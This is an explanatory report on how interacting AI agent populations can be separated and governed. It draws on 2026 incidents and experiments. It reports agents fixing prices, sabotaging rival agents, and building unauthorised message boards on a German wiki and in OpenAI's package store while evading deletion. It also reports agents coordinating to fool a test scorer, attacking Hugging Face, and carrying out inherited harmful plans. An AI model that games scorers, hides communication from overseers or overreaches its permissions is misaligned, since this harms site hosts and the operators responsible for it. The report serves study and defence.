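# Separating and governing populations of AI agents that already interact

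## AI agents, the channels between them, and what separating them means

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Companies use agents to write programs, research questions and answer customers, and private users run their own. More and more of these agents work in the same files, markets and websites, so one agent's output becomes another's input, although the two may have different owners and goals.

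Such connections are often useful, and many form without anyone planning them. They become a problem if somebody later wants to separate two groups of agents because one of them has leaked data, attacked a third party or become unreliable. Researchers in AI safety and governance don't yet know how far such separation is possible, whether it gets harder the longer people wait, or whether rules could serve the same purpose while the agents stay connected.

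### Agents, operators and channels

An agent works in a loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) breaks into three steps. The model plans, the surrounding software carries out the plan with whatever tools it has, and the outcome returns to the model, which plans again. A system that answers a prompt once and stops has no loop, and the paper does not count it as an agent. Contact between agents matters because each outcome can bring in text that another agent wrote, and that text can change the next plan.

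The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can change or stop it. An operator can start many copies from one specification, and each running copy is a separate agent with its own record of what it has read and done. The operator is often not the company that trained the model. For example, an insurer that runs a claims agent on someone else's model can switch the agent off or rewrite its instructions, but it usually cannot change the model's weights, the learned numbers that produce its behaviour.

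A channel is any path by which one agent's output can reach another. Direct messages are the simplest kind. *Agents of Chaos* presents a set of case studies with agents on an isolated server. Each agent had a human owner, its own machine and an email account, and a private Discord chat server connected the agents.

Delegating a task involves more than sending a message, because the receiving agent acts on the task and returns a result. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that fetches external data, writes a script to process it, and then delegates to another agent for a summary. An error in the fetched data would then pass through both agents, and the second agent's operator may never have seen the source.

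Agents can interact through shared storage without sending each other messages. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies around mid-2026, including marketplaces, insurers and start-ups, and found that few had connected their agents on purpose. Agents working for different employees could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

The public web is shared storage with no list of who reads it. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a small-scale equivalent, a public listings board in a pricing game. Three to eight agents played, each with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used the listings board to match one another's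 prices to the penny.

Agents can also affect one another through a shared machine, as in another of Anthropic's experiments. Anthropic assigned three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine, to rewrite one program on a fourth. It told each copy to use a different programming language and did not at first tell any of them about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate interference and began to obstruct one another, for instance by shutting down rival processes and locking rivals out. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

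No agent in that experiment had an address for any other. The state of the fourth machine was the channel: each agent found traces of the others' work there and acted on them. In many of the runs that ended peacefully, the agents proposed the truce in text files and in the notes attached to code changes, so the channel that carried the conflict carried the settlement too. (Anthropic designed the test after seeing something similar in real deployments, which makes it more than a laboratory curiosity, though it gives no figure for how often this happens outside.)

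### Populations and mixed ecosystems

A population is a set of agents grouped by a stated criterion. The criterion has to be stated because different criteria divide the same agents differently. The three copies in the rewriting experiment are one population when grouped by operator or by model, but three when grouped by goal.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a larger example. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents shared a message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI ran the agents on more than one model and had meant to keep them isolated. Grouping the agents by operator gives one population, grouping them by model gives at least two, and grouping them by behaviour separates the 700 from the rest.

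Agents can be grouped by operator to identify who has the power to stop them, by model to find those that probably share a flaw, or by behaviour to find those causing harm, though often only after they have caused some. If an instruction is to isolate the misbehaving agents, they are identified by behaviour, but operators have the power to isolate them, and the misbehaving agents may not match the agents that any one operator controls.

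Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, need a stricter definition because they model mathematically how a population grows or dies out. They count active AI systems, not machines, processes or individual model calls. A controller and its internal subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. A system joins the population when it starts to take part and can help add more members, whether it is new or was already running for somebody else. An agent can therefore change populations without changing its operator, model or machine, so even an operator with a perfect inventory of its own agents could be wrong about which population they belong to.

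A mixed ecosystem consists of agents from several operators that affect one another, with no single party in charge of them all. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much common governance binds the agents. One organisation runs every agent under singular governance, several organisations accept a shared set of rules under federated governance, and open environments have no central authority. Federated and open arrangements are both mixed ecosystems. A company can close a channel inside its own system by its own decision. In a federated system, it can invoke a contract or a platform's terms. In an open environment, it can withdraw its own agents or stop them reading certain sources, but it can do little about anyone else's agents.

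*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways that interactions between agents can fail. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite having the same goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. Collusion is cooperation where people don't want it, as in a market. Anthropic's work includes an example of each. Agents running on older models left most of their contributions unmerged when they built a computer game together, often because the contributions clashed. The rewriting agents fought, and the pricing agents fixed prices.

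Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, trouble with commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and new security weaknesses. Separating agents helps with some of these more than others. It can stop an error from spreading through a network, but it also restricts communication, and they list such restrictions as one source of unequal information. Ending collusion in one place by separating agents could cause miscoordination in another.

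### Agent economies and the default course

When agents trade with one another, the system they form begins to resemble an economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact, and describes such economies by their origin and permeability. An economy is intentional if somebody built it for a purpose, or emergent if it arose as a side effect of many people adopting agents. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside it can influence the world outside, and the reverse.

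The axes are independent, so all four combinations are possible. A sealed market that researchers build for safe experiments is intentional and impermeable. Tomašev and colleagues describe early proposals for AI sandboxes as intentional and permeable. An emergent economy might also be somewhat impermeable, for example if people and agents found it awkward to do business with each other. In an emergent and fully permeable economy, agents in practice take part in the ordinary human economy.

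Tomašev and colleagues expect this last combination. They write that, unless somebody changes course, a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. This is their paper's starting assumption, not a measurement, and they support it by pointing to the spread of agents and of common protocols for connecting them. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted a year later offer a partial check. The predicted direction seems right so far, but the predicted size is still a forecast. Unplanned contact was already possible at these companies through shared documents and through consumers' agents, which had begun to turn up as customers, but the companies had not yet deliberately linked agents across business functions.

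One reason to take the forecast seriously is that no single actor controls the boundary. Tomašev and colleagues make this point, but they also call permeability a controllable design variable. The two claims are only just compatible. Each operator decides what its own agents may connect to, and the permeability of the whole economy is the sum of those decisions. An operator that limits its agents' connections gives up the benefits of connection and leaves the economy about as permeable as before. Changing the boundary therefore requires many parties to act together, and if they fail to agree, the connections will probably stay.

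They also don't want to seal the agent economy off completely, because they think it would be useless without any exchange with the human one. The practical choice is therefore how permeable to make the boundary. They hope to limit the kind of contagion that people fear from automated trading. Trading algorithms are thought to have set off a sudden market collapse in the "flash crash" of 2010, and a similar crash among agents could spill over into the real economy if the boundary were permeable enough.

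### What separation consists of

Separating two populations of agents means closing the channels between them, removing what has passed through those channels, and replacing the services each population got from the other. This differs from permeability, which concerns the boundary between an agent economy and everything else.

Suppose the agents of two firms have maintained a codebase together for a year, and one firm wants to end the arrangement. Closing the channel means revoking access to the codebase, the bug tracker, the chat room and any web page where the agents left notes for one another. Removing the residue (what a population keeps from contact) means going through the code, the stored plans, the passwords that somebody disclosed, and perhaps a model that one firm has trained on the joint work. Replacing what each side relied on might mean finding someone to run the tests that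 the other firm's agents used to run.

A firm that only closes the channel may find that its agents still follow the other side's plans, or that its releases stop because nobody tests them. The order also matters. A firm that cleans up while a channel is still open may have to clean up again, and one that closes the channel before it has a replacement will interrupt its own work, though in an emergency it may have to accept that.

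Removal is the part an operator is least able to do alone. Reid and colleagues list "cross-boundary irreversibility" among the risk factors for agents of different organisations, meaning that once data has gone to another organisation, or an action there has taken effect, the sender cannot reverse it on its own, and any recourse is only as fast as people or legal processes. The firm in the example can delete its own copies of the joint plans, but it can only ask the other firm to delete its copies.

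Two hard cases test the definition. In the first, copies of one model act alike without communicating. Anthropic asked groups of agents to write short fiction with no guidance on the subject, and in several separate runs more than one agent called its first piece "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another exercise, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their working branch of a codebase the same name. Cutting agents in separate runs off from one another would not change such behaviour, because it comes from the model they share, but an observer might mistake it for coordination and try to separate them.

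The definition handles this correctly, I would suggest

Copies of a model in separate runs have no channel between them, so they already count as separate. Their similarity is still a danger, because if one makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. The remedy is to use a mix of models or give each copy different instructions and information, rather than separating them further. However, if a developer trains a model on records of contact between agents, every later copy carries the effects of that contact, including copies that have never interacted with another agent.

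The other hard case is a pair of agents that have never interacted directly but read the same web page. If neither can affect the page, as with a weather forecast, there is no channel between them to close. If one can edit the page, post a review on it or change a price listed there, the page is a channel, even if the agents' operators don't know of each other. Many pages fall between these cases because their rankings or stock levels change with what visitors do. The useful test is whether the second agent would have acted differently if the first had written something else.

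Agents can behave alike because they are similar or because they are in contact, and these causes are easy to confuse. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game had identical costs and ran on Claude models, so some of the matching could have come from their similarity and some from the listings board. Running the game with the board hidden would help distinguish these causes. Without such a test, an operator who sees two populations behave alike does not know whether there is anything to separate.

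### The argument about delay

The argument that late separation is costly runs as follows:

1. Channels between agents are hard to close.
2. Contact leaves residue, which outlasts the channel.
3. Connected groups can do things that small groups cannot.
4. Reliance on the connections grows.
5. Therefore late separation costs more than early separation.

As it stands, the argument has a gap. Only the claim about reliance mentions time. If a channel is exactly as hard to close on the first day as in the fifth year, the difficulty makes separation expensive but gives no reason to hurry. A simple way to see what the conclusion needs is to write the cost of separating two populations at time *t* as

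C(t) = K(t) + R(t) + S(t)

where K is the cost of closing the channels, R the cost of removing residue and S the cost of replacing lost services. The conclusion is that C rises with time. That could be true even if K fell, say because operators acquired better tools for finding channels, as long as R and S rose by more. It could also be false for a pair of populations that exchange little and can easily buy the same services elsewhere. So the premises need versions with time in them: that channels multiply, that residue accumulates, and that groups grow.

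The ability of connected groups matters in two ways. A large cooperating group may find new paths about as fast as operators close old ones, which raises K. It may also do more harm if it stays connected. That harm is not part of C, but it makes separation more urgent. Crawley and Tanaka's model supports the general idea. With enough cooperation, a population above a critical size grows while a smaller one shrinks, even though the individual agents are equally capable in both. They call it a toy theory and do not intend it to make precise predictions about real populations.

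The experimental support is weaker than it first looks. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum search open-source software for security flaws and compared them with agents that searched independently. The connected agents found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the connected agents also processed about 27 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents, and roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the directories Anthropic had directed the independent agents to search. Within those directories, the two groups seemed to find a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so connecting the agents changed what they found more clearly than it improved their efficiency.

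Reid and colleagues come closest to stating this conclusion. They argue that shared infrastructure, automatic circuit breakers and monitoring of whole populations are cheaper to build while open environments are still forming, and later become "expensive or impossible to retrofit". They give no cost figures, and their argument applies to separation only to the extent that separation depends on the same controls. They also found that planned coordination was still rare in mid-2026, so for most of the companies they consulted, reliance on other agents was probably low and separation would have caused little disruption. However, separating agents early means losing whatever they would have achieved while connected.

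Rules might make separation unnecessary. Operators could leave the channels open and restrict what agents do through them, with identity checks, spending limits or market rules such as the auctions that Tomašev and colleagues discuss. Such rules differ from separation partly in degree, because a rule that blocks some of the traffic through a channel partly closes it. Tomašev and colleagues say that guardrails can make a permeable economy relatively impermeable.

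Rules avoid most of the cost of replacing services, but they may require the same control over agents that separation does. Reid and colleagues point out that in an open environment, no party has the authority to issue and revoke identities for the whole population, and no single operator can stop a failure that is spreading through shared infrastructure. If rules bind only agents whose operators could have disconnected them, they are a cheaper substitute for separation where separation was already feasible, and neither covers the agents that nobody can disconnect.

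## Closing a channel that agents already use

The argument about delay starts from the premise that channels between agents are hard to close. We can test this with two incidents from 2026, in which agents run by OpenAI set up message boards that nobody had intended, one on a stranger's website and the other on a server inside OpenAI.

### The German wiki

DSE Wiki is a German-language programming site that anyone can edit. It is about 25 years old, and before 2026 it was almost unused, with 20 edits in a decade. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx and three other investigators, traced thousands of new edits on the site to AI agents. The agents were looking things up online to answer timed sets of questions. The investigators believe OpenAI meant the agents to read the web but not write on it.

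The earliest trace is from 11 May, when agents tried to edit a different public wiki. They made their first successful edit to DSE Wiki on 24 May and began by posting lists of useful links. Activity jumped on 16 June, and agents started to address one another directly and pool answers, so an agent that reached a question late could copy from one that had already seen it.

The investigators' dataset lists 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 agent names, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026). About 13,000 of those edits, nearly nine-tenths, came in the seven days from 16 June, more than three weeks after the first edit. Anyone who had looked at the site in early June would have seen relatively few edits.

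The site's administrator thought the pages were spam and began to delete them. Gulf News' *Researchers say thousands of AI agents turned an obscure German wiki* gives the investigators' estimates that, for five days, the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The agents also replaced the front page with their own collection of links nine times, and the administrator restored it each time. On 19 June an agent worked out that the administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

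The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July. The administrator then spent about five weeks clearing up.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what delay cost the host. If agents make *c* pages a day for *T* days while the host deletes *d* a day, the backlog at the end is (*c* − *d*)*T* pages, and clearing it at the same pace takes (*c* − *d*)*T*/*d* days. With 400 pages made and 100 deleted, that comes to 3*T*, so each extra day of activity added about three days of cleaning. (The five days would explain only about 15 days of clean-up. Presumably much of the rest went on pages that the agents had made earlier.)

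Deleting messages also left the channel open, because the agents could still post. The administrator could presumably have disabled editing. That would have affected few people on a nearly abandoned wiki, but on a busy one it would have shut out the intended users. The agents might also have gone elsewhere, since they were already using other sites. Fortune (2026) reported close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, and more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing pages. Researchers found these sites in September, but the agents had used at least the chemistry wiki during the same months as DSE Wiki. The longer list of sites therefore reflects better searching and is not by itself evidence that the number of channels grew.

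### What the investigators saw and what they inferred

The investigators could see the text and times of the edits and the names the agents used. They also had network addresses, and 98.5% of the suspect edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to volny.centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*. OpenAI-related addresses first visited the wiki on 21 June, the day before the edits stopped, and 33 of them visited on 26 June. The investigators could not see the agents' reasoning or anything inside OpenAI.

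From this they inferred that the agents were OpenAI's, that the agents were cheating on their task, and that OpenAI had probably stopped them. OpenAI confirmed the first inference on 5 September, after Reuters had reported the episode, when it acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. It did not confirm why the agents had stopped. It also did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency* (2026).

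The agents could also have stopped because their tasks ended. In the other incident, three weeks later, many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not say why, even with access to the transcripts. A sudden stop is therefore weak evidence that somebody intervened. The visits from OpenAI-related addresses a day earlier are better evidence, and intervention still seems the more likely explanation.

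### The message board inside OpenAI

The second board formed in Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted so that agents could install programs without open access to the internet. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. From the next day on, other agents found such notes and added their own, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

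OpenAI had several chances to notice the channel. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to agents that were using the store as an improvised message board during a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic made the store unavailable. OpenAI took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July.

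Agents were using a new board by 8 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the old one as "wiped and rebuilt", and Wijk and colleagues examined message records that support this. They date the first message on the main new board to the evening of 8 July and mention a less important board that agents had started about five hours earlier. So agents were communicating again about a day after the tests resumed.

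"Rebuilt" is slightly misleading, because the agents started a new board with a different feature of the same software and did not restore the old messages. OpenAI had cleared the old board as a side effect of the repair, and the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. The episode shows how fast a channel can return when an operator fixes a server without knowing what agents use it for. It is much weaker evidence that a deliberate attempt to close the channel would have failed. The agents on the new board also ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed, so they may have been more inclined than other agents to look for one.

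The new board grew much faster than the wiki had. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the roughly 1,200 agents on it had posted over 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they used the board to work on fooling the test's automated scorer. That work led to an attack on Hugging Face by about 700 of the agents.

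The counts are probably the right order of magnitude but not exact. They cover only the main board, and Wijk and colleagues note that their data is missing a small part of the relevant communication. The researchers also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

On 19 July, after another security alert, OpenAI stopped the active tests. Early on 20 July, its responders disabled 311 sections of the package store that agents had used for messages. That day it also blocked access to the store from the research environment, and it later removed the store from that environment. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down every run of the model family involved. On 29 July it found one more version of the model still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too.

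By then, traffic on the main board had already fallen sharply, towards the end of 13 July, after many runs had ended. OpenAI took ten weeks from the first note to decide to act, then closed the known paths within about a day and ended most of the runs within a few more. Because activity had already dropped, this doesn't show that OpenAI could have halted 1,200 agents at their busiest, although it had the means to end their runs.

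When OpenAI closed the package store, agents could no longer pass messages through it, but they also lost something they needed for installing ordinary software.

### Unplanned paths in other systems

OpenAI's package store might have been an unusual weak point. To see whether other systems have similar ones, Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab audited 14 agent deployments across 15 public code repositories (*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). The deployments cover agents that write code, browse the web, and operate phones or business software. In each, an evaluator gives agents separate tasks and might reasonably assume that the agents cannot reach one another.

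The team read the default settings and published configurations to find places where separate runs shared a network, folder or service that agents could write to. Most of its findings are candidate paths, which look open in the source code. It then tested selected paths and controls in five small experiments on its own machines.

One experiment used mini-SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent that runs each task in a container, which separates a program from others on the same computer. The team started two containers with the standard settings and no shared folder, placed three newly generated strings of text in the first, and read all three from the second. When the team set the second container's network to "none", the read failed, but programs inside the container still ran. In Harbor, an evaluation system that gives each project its own network by default, a similar direct read between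 two projects failed without any change to the settings.

No AI model took part in these experiments, and the researchers supplied the address of the other container themselves. The audit thus shows that a path was open, but not that an agent would find it or use it. Wu and colleagues are careful about this. They treat hidden paths as one hypothesis about how OpenAI's agents converged on their boards, alongside common inputs and independent discovery. (They separately test whether agents carry on with harmful plans inherited from other agents, which is a question about residue.)

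Unlike the two incidents, the audit describes a channel that was trivial to close. It took one setting, which gets no harder to change over time. But this works only if somebody knows the path exists and the agent can do without a network. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, so cutting the network would have stopped some legitimate work. Giving each run its own network is less drastic, but it doesn't close the channel if those networks lead to the same writable service, as OpenAI's runs led to the same package store.

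### Hosts, operators and what happens when there are many

The host of a channel and the operator of the agents have different powers. The wiki's administrator could delete pages and restore the front page, but the agents kept writing. OpenAI could end the runs. Hugging Face had far more expertise than the administrator but was in a similar position. It detected the intrusion, replaced at least some of the stolen credentials and disclosed the attack on 16 July, but none of this gave it control over the agents.

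An operator's power to intervene is of little use until the operator notices a reason to use it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, not yet knowing that its own agents were the intruders. It made the connection three days later, partly because credentials in its investigation matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

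So the cases support only part of the premise. The channels were hard for an outsider to close, but the operator could close them fairly easily, though it had trouble noticing them.

As far as anyone knows, each case also had a single operator. In a mixed ecosystem, the host might need many operators to act. Suppose each operator has a 90% chance of noticing the problem and stopping its agents within a week, independently of the others. With ten operators, the chance that all of them do so is about 35%. With fifty, it is about 0.5%. These figures would change if the operators' chances were linked. A public warning from the host could raise everyone's chances together, while operators who rely on the same monitoring product might all miss the same problem.

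The host may not need every operator to stop its agents. The wiki's administrator could remove about 100 pages a day while 400 new ones appeared. If operators responsible for three-quarters of the new pages had stopped, the administrator would have kept up with the rest, and any further reduction would have let the backlog shrink. A few large operators could be enough if they produced most of the traffic. Partial cooperation works better for clutter than for secrets, because if agents are passing around a stolen password, two that are still connected may be enough to do the damage.

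Small operators pose a different problem. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how Wikipedia's editors dealt with a single agent. One editor posted a string of characters intended to trigger a safety feature in Claude models, and the agent stopped posting. Another editor blocked its account. Less than a week later, the blocking editor asked what the agent had been for, and it answered on its own talk page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit. Somebody posted the string again, but it had no effect, and the agent tried to file a complaint about the editor. The editors could limit where the agent wrote, but only its operator could reliably switch it off, and they first had to find out who that was.

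### Why agent traffic is hard to pick out

A website's only information about who is visiting comes from the requests it receives. Each request comes with a network address, the page wanted, and usually the name of the visitor's software, which the software supplies itself. According to collusion.wiki, the agents on DSE Wiki had installed Chromium, the open-source browser that Google's Chrome is built on. A single request from an agent using such a browser can look the same as a request from a person.

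Speed and volume can give an agent away, but an agent that makes only one request can look like a person, and one that makes many can look like an ordinary crawler. Search engines, archives and companies collecting training data all read websites automatically. Business Today's *OpenAI agent sparks chaos again; Wikimedia flags millions of requests, unauthorised edits* reports that bots account for 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia.

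Wikipedia's policies allow bots to edit if their owners disclose them and the community approves. But people can edit without that approval, so an agent whose operator doesn't disclose it can edit as if it were a person. The approval process therefore screens only the operators who apply. To screen the rest, Wikipedia would have to check everyone who edits, and each check would deter some people.

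The Wikimedia Foundation searched for activity by OpenAI's agents and said on 5 October 2026 that it had found edits it believed came from them, and that nobody had sought approval for them, according to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026). Almost all the edits were tests in areas set aside for practice, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool and may have been malicious. The agents had also sent millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of database queries, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

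About five months passed between the outage and the public explanation, and Wikimedia found the activity by looking specifically for one company's agents. In Engadget's *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, Selena Deckelmann, complained of the "difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Wikipedia's size helps explain the difficulty. It gets up to 15 billion page views a month, and even nine million requests would equal only about 0.06% of that, although software requests and page views aren't quite the same thing.

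Wikimedia had also been slow to identify the cause of a traffic surge in May and June 2025. It discovered only after improving its detection that the traffic came from AI bots trying to pass as people, according to ZDNet Korea's *위키피디아 "유료 API 사용·무단 스크래핑 중단" 요청*.

Better detection has limits when agents are a small share of visitors. In a hypothetical case, a site gets a million visits a day, 1,000 of them from undeclared agents. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of other visits would flag 950 agent visits and 9,990 others, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes. The site could block every flagged visit and turn away thousands of people, or have somebody check the flagged visits by hand, which is the sort of effort Deckelmann described.

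DSE Wiki was an easy case by comparison, because hardly anyone else was editing it and around half of the agents' accounts reportedly had names that seemed to refer to OpenAI. Even so, the administrator took their edits for spam, and outsiders identified the agents only after they had stopped. The names alone would have proved little, since anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username and some of the agents impersonated the site's moderators.

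Finding an agent doesn't establish whether it is using a channel. Some agents that Wikimedia links to OpenAI wrote notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but the foundation found no evidence that other agents had used the notes to coordinate. According to OpenAI's account of its own incident, unauthorised communication often began with an agent leaving a note for its own later use, and became a conversation when other agents found it. The host can't tell from the note itself whether a second agent has read it.

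Deckelmann wants AI companies to make their systems easy for site owners to identify, so that owners can choose how to deal with them. Such identifiers would move much of the work from the host to the operator, who already knows which traffic is its own. But OpenAI apparently believed that the agents on DSE Wiki could not write to the web at all, and an operator is unlikely to label edits that it thinks its agents cannot make. Operators would therefore have to label everything their agents send, including requests that seem only to read.

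## What remains after a channel is closed

Closing a channel stops further contact between agents but doesn't undo earlier contact. When OpenAI shut agents out of its package store in July 2026, they could no longer post messages there. But any agent still running kept what it had already read on the board until OpenAI ended its run.

After a channel is closed, an agent may keep a saved memory, a plan it has adopted, or information it should not have. If a developer trains a model on records of the contact, some of this material may also end up in the model's weights. An operator can remove much of this residue if it can find every copy and the copies are on its own machines.

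### Records and memories

A language model doesn't retain anything between sessions on its own, so many agents use a memory system that saves text and retrieves it later. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes one such system, mem0. When new messages arrive, the software looks up related memories and gives them to a language model along with the messages. The model then writes new memories, for example by extracting a fact, updating an older one or summarising a session. Later prompts include these memories, so the model writes new memories partly from old ones. In one test, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of dialogue.

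Suppose that, in the earlier example of the shared codebase, one firm's agent tells the other's that it can safely skip a certain test. The second agent saves the message and later includes the advice in a summary of the project. If its operator deletes the message, the summary still contains the advice.

The underlying storage also keeps copies. Deleted rows can stay in unused parts of a database, search indexes can retain deleted entries, and backups keep what was there before the deletion. Version 2.2.1 of mem0 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. An agent would not normally read an unused part of a database, so these copies matter mainly if the information is secret. A surviving summary matters more because the agent may act on it.

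*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines correct deletion as removing a message and everything the model derived from it. Current memory systems do not support this. To track what was derived, the paper proposes a program that sits between the user and the model and keeps a graph of which messages led to which. Deleting a message then also deletes every message that followed from it, directly or indirectly. This makes the model somewhat less useful, since a derived message may also contain things the operator wanted to keep.

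The operator has to set up the graph before agents start copying memories. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a system that summarizes its memories without recording their sources destroys the links that a later deletion would follow. So an operator that starts tracking sources after a year of contact can trace new memories but perhaps not the old ones. Another survey, *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), lists verifiable deletion and the tracking of derived copies among the least studied parts of agent memory.

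Tracking helps, but it doesn't solve everything. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test with 30 harmful entries in an agent's memory and seven procedures for cleaning it. The score for each procedure is

score = H(E, U) × N

where E measures how fully the procedure removes the harmful entries, U how much useful memory it keeps, and N how well it stops the harmful material from coming back. H is the harmonic mean, which is low if either of its inputs is low. With E = 0.8, U = 0.9 and N = 1, for instance, the score would be about 0.85. The best procedure, which deleted entries from untrusted sources, scored 0.64.

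That procedure removed four of the five kinds of harmful entry. The fifth was an instruction embedded in an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source, and no automatic procedure could remove it without also deleting the useful fact. The software can set such entries aside for a person to review. After a long collaboration, a large share of an agent's memories might be mixed in this way, and reviewing them could take a lot of work.

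An operator could instead wipe the whole store. This scores zero on the test because it keeps nothing useful, but an operator that has to separate two populations quickly might reasonably prefer it. Wiping loses little if the agents have learned little, and more as useful memories build up.

Copies also survive in audit records, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). An operator needs those records to work out what its agents have received, so deleting them early makes the rest of the clean-up harder. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests restricting access to the content of each step more tightly than access to the basic record of what happened, which would at least limit who can read the content.

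### Plans taken over from another agent

An agent can receive a plan in a message, find one in a shared file or resume a task that another agent left unfinished. Wu and colleagues, who also audited unintended paths between agents, tested how often agents continue a harmful plan. Their RogueHandoff-20 test has 20 scenarios, including software releases, refunds, medical privacy and the shutdown of a model. In each, the agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that does something prohibited and a fourth that resolves the matter safely. A protected log records what the agent does, so writing about the prohibited action does not count as harm.

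Each model faced every scenario under three conditions: a legitimate task, a direct request to take a harmful, prohibited action, and a history in which an earlier agent was about to take that action, followed only by an instruction to continue. The percentages are the share of scenarios in which the model took the prohibited action.

| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Inherited plan |
|---|---|---|---|
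| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm occurred in 0 to 5% of cases with legitimate tasks and 40 to 95% of cases with an inherited plan. Inherited plans also led to harm 5 to 45 percentage points more often than direct requests did. A model that usually refuses a harmful request may still carry out the same action if it looks like work in progress.

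These numbers are rough, because Wu and colleagues ran each model only once per scenario and condition. A model that did no harm in 20 legitimate tasks could still have a true harm rate of nearly 14%. Qwen's 5-point difference comes from two scenarios that got worse and one that got better, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek did worse in nine scenarios and better in none, which is much harder to dismiss as chance.

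The researchers also created the plans for the test, and plans that arise naturally may have a different effect. No agent found a plan by itself or passed one on, so the test doesn't show that plans arise and spread spontaneously. The instruction to continue may also have contributed, since an agent could take it as approval of the plan. Wu and colleagues recommend that an agent get fresh authorisation before acting on inherited work.

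An operator can look for an adopted plan by comparing what an agent is doing with the task it was given. Wu and colleagues suggest watching for repeated attempts at forbidden actions, unexpected writes to shared storage, and plans that persist after someone corrects the agent. The absence of harm is a poor sign of recovery. When DeepSeek inherited only part of a plan, it did no harm in any of 60 runs, but it never completed the safe action. It either ran out of time or left the task unresolved.

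Ending an agent's session can be enough to remove a plan. The plan is in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each step, and the model's weights are unchanged, so a new session starts without it. Wu and colleagues propose resetting affected sessions but did not test this. The main risk is that the new session reads the same plan from a file or a saved memory and adopts it again, since a reset does not make the agent more resistant to it.

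Restarting also throws away unfinished work, so it would be useful to correct agents while they run. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) show why cutting off the source of a bad plan is not enough. They introduced attacking agents into a group for one round of discussion and compared two defences, one that dealt only with the attackers and one that also dealt with the agents they had persuaded. When the persuaded agents were left alone, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for attacks through memory and 30% higher for attacks through tools.

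INFA-Guard uses a neural network to classify each agent as an attacker, a persuaded agent or an unaffected one, based on the messages and who is connected to whom. It replaces attackers with copies of an unaffected agent. A language model removes harmful content from persuaded agents' replies, so that these agents and their neighbours mostly see sound information in the next round.

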